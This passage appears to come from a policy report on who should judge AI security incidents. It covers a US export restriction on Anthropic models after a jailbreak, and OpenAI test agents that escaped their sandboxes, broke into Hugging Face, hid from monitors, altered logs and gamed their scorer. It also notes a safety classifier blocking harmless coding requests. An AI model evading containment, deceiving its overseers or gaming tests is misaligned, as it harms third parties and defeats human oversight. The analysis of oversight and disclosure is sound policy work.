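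Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the deemed export rule, which applies to a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and a Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The department might answer that a foreign laboratory could distil the model from its answers, as Anthropic has often warned. That possibility should not turn every answer into a release of the model, because the rule excludes compiled programs, the form of software that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to the source code.

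The department could also argue that the models' answers count as technology under the regulations. Users receive those answers, and Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology broadly enough that instructions for carrying out a cyberattack might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the whole models and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer. The department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep such answers from foreign users, which was the fact in dispute.

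Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock has the better argument on remote use, mainly because BIS's own opinions support it. The department would have a stronger case on the weights, since anyone who receives a copy has the technology itself. A letter could stop a developer from sending weights to a foreign office, but it would do little against theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement.

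### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

In his letter, Lutnick cited as legal grounds the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, but he gave no evidence of that risk. He also did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

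One official told reporters that the company's "recklessness" was to blame, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also mentions reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

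Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

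The public evidence on Amazon's report favours Anthropic. The government had a better argument, which it left out of the letter. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and researchers had found a gap in them within two days. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, and an official could reasonably want the model withdrawn before that happened. But the same argument applied on 8 June, when the government had raised no objection to the release, and it still applied when the government lifted the controls.

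### Amazon as investor, supplier and source

GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing power, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing.

A shutdown would hurt Amazon's investment in Anthropic, which is a reason to take its warning seriously. But Amazon also has interests as a cloud provider. It sells to governments and wants their trust, and its customers would suffer if hackers had a better tool. In a statement, it described itself as a leading cloud provider whose advice governments often seek on security risks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the department restricted only Anthropic's. It is unclear whether he expected any restriction, or whether the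 White House had asked Amazon to test Fable.

Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, as a careful researcher would. Officials also learned of the problem without relying on Anthropic's judgment of how serious it was, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's executives were able to keep a breach from the government. But Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, so it was not an independent assessor. The Commerce Department could have asked Anthropic for a written reply and had its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation run the same tasks on weaker models. A first check would not have taken weeks, since by the night of the shutdown Anthropic said it had already confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described.

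Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, denied that the order came from a phone call. He told a House committee in July that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center has more expertise than BIS on this question, but if Anthropic described the center's view correctly, that view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order against the original version.

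### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, including Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but resumed, and on 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order.

He now found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Fable 5 stayed restricted, although it had stronger safeguards. The department was evidently considering who would use a model as well as what the model could do, which makes sense when the risk is diversion.

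Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he did not elaborate and that it was not clear how the company had met the department's concerns. He also kept the right to change the scope of the restrictions and to revise the list of approved organisations at any time.

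The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, wrote that this followed a review of the national security concerns. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

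Anthropic published the changes and commitments that accompanied the return:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the user.
- Before a broad release, designated agencies will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both.
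- Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and give officials its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse created under Executive Order 14409.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

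The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially in routine coding. Some users complained within days that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. As published, the promise to notify officials covers jailbreaks and misuse but does not mention theft of model weights.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The companies would be writing the test for their own products, but the Commerce Department had published no test. The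 closest thing to one was an official's remark to Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration.

### Nobody had to review the decision

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying an emerging technology.

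Kessler confirmed at the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. Those departments might have asked why the ban covered allies, or what would happen to defenders who relied on the models. To avoid delay, Commerce could have imposed a short restriction first and convened them over the weekend.

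No court ruled on the order. Legion, a litigation-technology start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The doubts about remote access therefore remain unresolved, and the department could send a similar letter to another developer.

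No judge has examined the record behind the June order, but one has ruled on an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the administration. In February and March the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, which encouraged suspicion that the government was punishing the company again. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's measures, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The government had to hand over the record behind its decision, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes that record as "slim".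 This does not show that the evidence for the June order was equally thin, because there were specific reasons for concern in June, including a report from a company with a stake in Anthropic's success.

Other developers adjusted without a ruling. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

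## The Hugging Face intrusion, reported by its victim

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research model that it never meant to release. It ran both as agents on isolated computers, but the agents got onto the internet. During the intrusion, between 11 and 13 July 2026, they copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

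Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters. Hugging Face therefore decided to involve the state without knowing who had attacked it.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

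| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, but the leaders of the response do not grasp what the agents' messages mean |
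| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare evidence |
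| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Reuters' sources said the companies first spoke on 20 July, but OpenAI's report says they first spoke on 17 July. The sources may have meant the first conversation about who was behind the attack, because on 17 July OpenAI asked only what any worried customer would ask.

OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to confirm what the alert meant. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself.

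OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads what models write as they reason, but was not using it on these tests. In its current form, the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A duty to report incidents within hours would not have helped while nobody at the company had recognised the incident.

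### What the victim could tell the FBI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the whole intrusion. The staff first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI. Two months later, American agencies accused Z.AI and five other Chinese companies of distillation.

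Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it or who was running it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. A foreign intelligence service would have been a reasonable suspect too. An official grading the incident on 17 July would have known of a skilled but unidentified intruder, and could have mistaken an American company's accident for a foreign attack. OpenAI could have corrected that mistake from its records, but only after it thought to check them.

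Hugging Face also could not tell the FBI what the intrusion showed about the abilities of OpenAI's research model, because outsiders did not know that the model existed. This evidence probably mattered most to the state, since Hugging Face's losses were modest and it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI's statement of 21 July lists the steps it was taking, including work with Hugging Face and briefings for a board committee. It does not mention telling any government agency, though the company may have done so privately.

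Hugging Face went to law enforcement within days, and it had no reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. Officials cannot always rely on such a report, because it requires an outside victim able to detect the attack. From 13 to 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster, which nobody outside the company could have reported. The same is true when a thief quietly copies a developer's model weights, since the developer is the only victim.

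### The White House and the attorneys general

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). It can monitor an incident without deciding whether it is a national security matter, and no agency is publicly known to have made that decision. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business.

State officials made more specific demands. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the company might have broken state and federal law. They told him to preserve records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until OpenAI could show it could run the tests safely. A halt would have reduced the danger of another escape, but OpenAI and the government would have learned less about what new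 models could do.

The attorneys general relied on consumer protection and privacy law and took their facts from news reports and what the two companies had published. None of them represents California, New York or Illinois, the three states that have passed laws on reporting AI incidents.

### The August report and the German wiki

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. It conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and promised clearer rules on who must react to an alert and who can stop a test. The list of decisions it planned to assign includes notifying affected parties but does not mention notifying the government.

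METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published a separate analysis the same day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two groups found about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June and the later attack on its own network. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said such terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. METR and Redwood did get about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, far more than any outsider saw after the 2023 breach at OpenAI.

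Nine days later the public learned of an earlier case. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German wiki about programming, as a bulletin board in the spring, and that company officials had kept quiet about it for weeks after finding out. Over about two months, agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on how to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent pointed the others to a backup.

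OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives. It also said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. By 9 September, researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

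Anyone may edit DseWiki, so the agents did not have to break in, and it would be hard to call the episode a national security matter because of damage to the site. It mattered to officials because it showed, before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI's agents were coordinating where the company was not looking. OpenAI has not said whether it knew about the wiki at that time. After the July attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. It would not say when it received the report, so it may have known before Congress did.

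### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
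- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four definitions, almost word for word, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). In California and New York they apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The procedures differ somewhat:

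| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | In force | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

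In California and New York, the 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, from the Illinois Senate Democrats, lists the recipients in Illinois.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

Only California's law was in force in July, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident require actual harm, and the attack caused nowhere near enough. (This is Mackenzie Arnold, not the Arnold who would classify the riskiest models.) The fourth definition covers deception, and they doubt that the attack meets every part of it.

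They first question whether the agents' behavior was deceptive. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they were using every available means to complete a task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for tests is less of an obstacle, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set problems, not to see whether a model would deceive the company and attack a third party. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet, because a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

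The case for a duty to report looks stronger after the August reports than it did when Arnold and Llerena wrote. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This behavior looks like deception against the developer's monitoring. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that current models made loss-of-control incidents possible. A company lawyer could still reply that fooling a test scorer is a minor deception, and that a general warning about AI does not show that this incident increased catastrophic risk.

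Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection still holds. A developer can't tell whether it must report until it works out whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk increased, but officials want the report to find out those same things. OpenAI took five weeks to publish its account of the agents' motives. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that it had not discovered one until it finished its investigation.

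It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent California a report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries, due from January 2027, will leave out company names.

### Theft of weights without an injury

In the first definition, "that results in death or bodily injury" follows a phrase covering access to the weights, changes to them and copying, so the condition applies to all three. If nobody is hurt, the definition therefore excludes both a saboteur who secretly alters a model and a spy who copies it.

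The $1 billion threshold does not fill the gap when a human steals a model's weights with a copied password. A leading model may be worth more than that, and California's law counts intangible property, but the definition of catastrophic risk also requires a model to do something harmful. If an AI agent stole the weights without human direction, a lawyer could argue that the theft met the definition. But the developer would still have its own copy, so the lawyer would have to show that copying a model amounts to the "loss of" it.

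Suppose the intruder who copied the weights of Alder's best unreleased model was working for a foreign intelligence service. Alder, the invented developer, would not have to report the theft to California. The foreign service has had the weights for eight months when a criminal gang obtains the copy and uses it to disable a hospital's systems, and a patient dies. Alder must now report the theft within 15 days because it has resulted in a death, provided that someone connects the attack to Alder's model.

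The definition mentions only weights, not research, so OpenAI would not have had to report the 2023 breach even if the hacker had stolen its most valuable training methods.

One argument for keeping the definition narrow is that foreign espionage is a federal responsibility. Another is that state offices would have to protect the reports from thieves, as CISA must. California's legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. But the law applies to only a few large developers, and they should rarely have a stolen model to report. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft even when it caused no harm, but would let companies send a brief notice first and the details later. This would place little burden on developers. Leaving the subject to the federal government would be easier if a federal reporting duty were already in force, but CIRCIA's rule is not.

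### The European rules

European Union rules come closer to covering the theft of weights. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The specific deadlines are in a code of practice from July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the copying of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself. It allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 after a death, and 15 after other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If Alder had signed the code, it would have to report the weekend theft within five days of learning about it, even though nobody was hurt.

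The code is voluntary, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death and damage to property but does not mention theft, so a company that had not signed could argue that it need not report one. A developer might also argue that the Act does not cover a research model it has never put on the European market, like the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

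The EU's AI Office, which would receive a report sent to Brussels, has limited authority over security. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act leaves those powers untouched. The Office can ask Alder what happened and whether its model is safe to sell in Europe. But only France can decide whether the theft threatens French national security, and the Office has no intelligence service, so it would have to depend on national governments to find out who the thief was working for.

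### What a state or EU office could do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services would have similar trouble judging the theft of a model. Its reporting form is only required to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The office might not learn who the intruder was, whether the copy was complete or what the model could do. New York's form covers the same four things. Arnold and Llerena think states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security, and expect the federal government to take the lead.

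California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General may send incident reports to the federal government after they "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may send reports to other governmental entities, considering factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger. Neither state requires its officials to notify the federal government, sets a deadline for doing so or names the agency that should receive the report. A California official with a report of stolen model weights would have to decide whether to send it to the FBI, CISA, the NSA or none of them.

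Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are another possible source of information about incidents during such use, and one might expect OpenAI's next summary to cover agents escaping from its tests. But the law permits passing on only reports of critical safety incidents and complaints from employees, not these summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. New York allows its office to share both reports and summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits on sharing confusing, because the summaries may well contain the information most relevant to national security.

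Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of other countries with which it has a confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for American officials to benefit from European reports. The Commerce Department might qualify as a regulatory authority, but an intelligence agency such as the NSA probably would not. If Alder reported a theft to Brussels within five days and told nobody in Washington, the people best placed to identify the thief might have to wait for a regulator to pass on the report.

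Victims can also report to the states. California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and New York will have to do the same, but neither state has to review the reports. In July, Hugging Face would have had to describe an attack by an unidentified model and explain why the attack met a definition that depends on what the model did to its developer. Calling the FBI, which needed only evidence of a break-in, was simpler.

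Both states can let a developer meet its state reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. Bills in Congress might produce such a rule, but none had become law by early December 2026.

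## What the cases show about who should judge

The table sets the eight cases against the five questions.

| Case | Who judged | On what information | By what test | How fast | With what review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 breach | OpenAI's executives | The company's own traces | Did the hacker take customer data or have ties to a state? | Within months | OpenAI's board |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A board of ten agencies | What the agencies know, without the vendor | Published questions, with no weights | Up to 13 business days, then a monthly meeting | Appeal to the National Security Council |
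| Delay of an SEC filing | The Attorney General | The company's request and other agencies' advice | Would publicity be dangerous? | Four business days | No appeal for the company |
| CIRCIA (rule not yet in force) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company's 72-hour report | Is demonstrable harm likely? | No deadline | No appeal; briefings to Congress |
| Covert distillation | Developers, then the White House and three agencies | Account records and unpublished government information | None stated | Over six months from Anthropic's post to the joint advisory | None |
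| Theft of Google's research | Prosecutors, a jury and a judge | Google's records and other evidence usable in court | Did the thief intend or know that a foreign government would benefit? | Over four years from first upload to ruling | The judge, then an appeals court |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Amazon's warning and officials' own evaluation | Could foreign military intelligence get the models? | About a day | None required |
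| Hugging Face intrusion | The victim | Its own records | Had someone broken in? | Within days | None |

The Attorney General comes closest to having the information needed to assess a theft, because the company describes what happened and the FBI adds what other agencies know. But the Attorney General decides only whether publicity would be dangerous. The other judges had larger gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI's executives had no intelligence about their hacker, and Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it.

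Most of the tests also depend on the thief's identity or intentions, or on the effects of publicity, rather than on what a thief could do with a stolen model. The Commerce Department did consider what a foreign army might do with two models, but nobody had stolen them.

Most fast decisions had little review, and the only judge to examine the evidence in public took years. But slow decisions were not always reviewed either. The agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation took months and gave the companies no hearing. How much review a decision needs depends on its effects. If Hugging Face had been wrong to call the FBI, some agents would have wasted a few days, whereas the Commerce Department's action left customers around the world without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks.

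### Why a company may stay silent

A simple model shows why a company might sensibly keep quiet about an incident that the government would want to know about. Suppose that notifying officials of a serious incident would avert harm worth *H*, perhaps because the FBI arrests a broker before he resells a stolen file. The company gets a share *s* of that benefit. It believes the incident is serious with probability *p*, and notifying costs it *c* in legal fees, staff time and the risk of lawsuits. A company that considers only its own interests notifies when

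*s* × *p* × *H* > *c*.

The public gets the whole benefit, so it would want the company to notify when *p* × *H* > *c*. The company's threshold for *p* is *c*/(*sH*), which is 1/*s* times the public's threshold of *c*/*H*. A company that gets a twentieth of the benefit notifies only when the probability that the incident is serious is more than twenty times the public's threshold.

Suppose Alder, a hypothetical AI developer, has had part of its training code stolen. If the theft is serious, notifying the government would avert $1 billion of harm, 5 percent of which would fall on Alder. Notifying costs $5 million. Alder will therefore notify only if it thinks the chance of a serious theft is above 10 percent, while the public would want it to notify at anything above 0.5 percent. If Alder's lawyers put the chance at 3 percent, notifying would avert $30 million of expected harm, but only $1.5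 million of that would be Alder's. This is less than the cost of notifying, so Alder stays silent.

Congress could change Alder's answer by making notification cheaper or silence more expensive. Suppose liability protection cuts the cost of notifying to $2 million. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill on AI developers, would set a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, if Alder stayed silent for 90 days after the deadline and had a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $18 million.

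| Rule | Alder notifies above | The public wants a call above |
|---|---|---|
| No protection or penalty | 10% | 0.5% |
| Liability protection | 4% | 0.2% |
| Penalty only if the theft proves serious | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Protection and that penalty | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Penalty for any unreported theft | Always | 0.5% |

With the 3 percent estimate, neither liability protection nor a penalty for serious thefts is enough on its own to make Alder call, but the two together are just enough. (Liability protection lowers the public's threshold only if it produces a real saving, such as lower legal fees, and not if it only spares Alder from paying people it has harmed.) In the last row, Alder owes the penalty whether or not the theft was serious, so the expected fine exceeds the cost of notifying, and Alder no longer gains by arguing that the theft was minor. But Alder will also report thefts so unlikely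 to matter that the public would rather it didn't. This kind of penalty therefore works best when it covers only events that are usually serious, such as the copying of a complete set of model weights.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It takes the company's estimate of *p* as given, but a company without intelligence about the thief may estimate it far too low, as OpenAI's executives may have done in 2023. A company may also care about the public or its standing with officials, which raises its effective share.

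A developer can even gain from notifying. Reporting foreign copying, however minor, may win it support for export controls that hurt its competitors. Anthropic had such an interest when it accused three Chinese developers of copying, though that does not make its evidence wrong.

In July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a related Senate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which follows the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. The bill would lower *c* if it copies that law's protection from lawsuits, but it is about sharing information, and a company could still choose to say nothing.

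### Too many reports, too broad a label

The benefit *H* depends on officials doing something useful with the report. Suppose an agency can properly assess 20 reports a year but receives 200, with no good way to tell them apart. A serious report then has a one in ten chance of proper assessment, and the expected benefit of notifying falls from $1 billion to $100 million. The public's threshold for notifying rises from 0.5 to 5 percent. Alder's share of the benefit is then at most $5 million, which is what a call costs, so it gains nothing by notifying even when it is certain that the theft is serious. An agency that collects too many reports can therefore lose the voluntary ones it most needs.

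Officials would sort reports rather than choose them at random, but to sort them well they need facts that companies rarely have in the first few days, such as who the thief was. CISA expects CIRCIA to bring in more than fifty reports a day. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* reflects the same worry about volume. It would make agencies assess whether reviewing software flaws in AI systems would produce an "unduly large volume of notifications" to vendors. A duty to report only stolen frontier models would produce far fewer reports. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and five companies are unlikely to have 200 models stolen in a year.

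Officials and companies can apply the national security label too broadly even if the number of reports stays manageable. Officials can use it to keep an embarrassing mistake secret, and companies can use it to avoid awkward questions from customers. The government can also use it against a company in an unrelated dispute, as the administration arguably did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A president who dislikes a developer's politics could use a vague power over "national security incidents" against it, especially if the developer had to report its own incidents.

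A missed theft is usually harder to undo than a false alarm, because nobody can recall a copied model once it has been stolen, while officials can withdraw a mistaken finding. This is a good reason to set a low threshold for telling officials about an incident in confidence. It is a much weaker reason to set a low threshold for restricting a product or classifying research, because those responses also do lasting damage.

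### The company, with an auditor looking on

A company has the wrong incentives for judging whether its own security incident is a national security matter, and it has only some of the relevant facts. The best argument for leaving the decision to the company is that its engineers know what the thief took and can act within minutes. A confidential discussion among a few executives is also less likely to leak than a report sent to several agencies.

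An auditor could improve the incentives. The leading companies accepted some outside checks under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. The White House task force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to form internal safety teams by the same date, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January.

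An auditor might have found the 2023 breach at OpenAI within a year and asked why nobody had called the FBI, which would have been better than the breach coming to light in a newspaper. But an auditor without access to intelligence knows no more about the hacker than the company does, and usually arrives long after the breach. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem for the annual audits it requires, by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and barring the developer from making payment depend on the result.

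Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In their letter of 16 September, two weeks before the Accord was signed, they also said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Their complaint about voluntary commitments applies to the Accord too. No statute requires a company to stay in it, although withdrawing would break a promise to the President and may harm the company in practice.

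### One responsible agency

Giving the job to a single official has large advantages in the first hours. Nobody can assume that another department is dealing with the theft, and the company has one number to call. Congress also has one person to question if things go wrong.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out the most developed proposal of this kind for AI incidents. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim"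 in that document.

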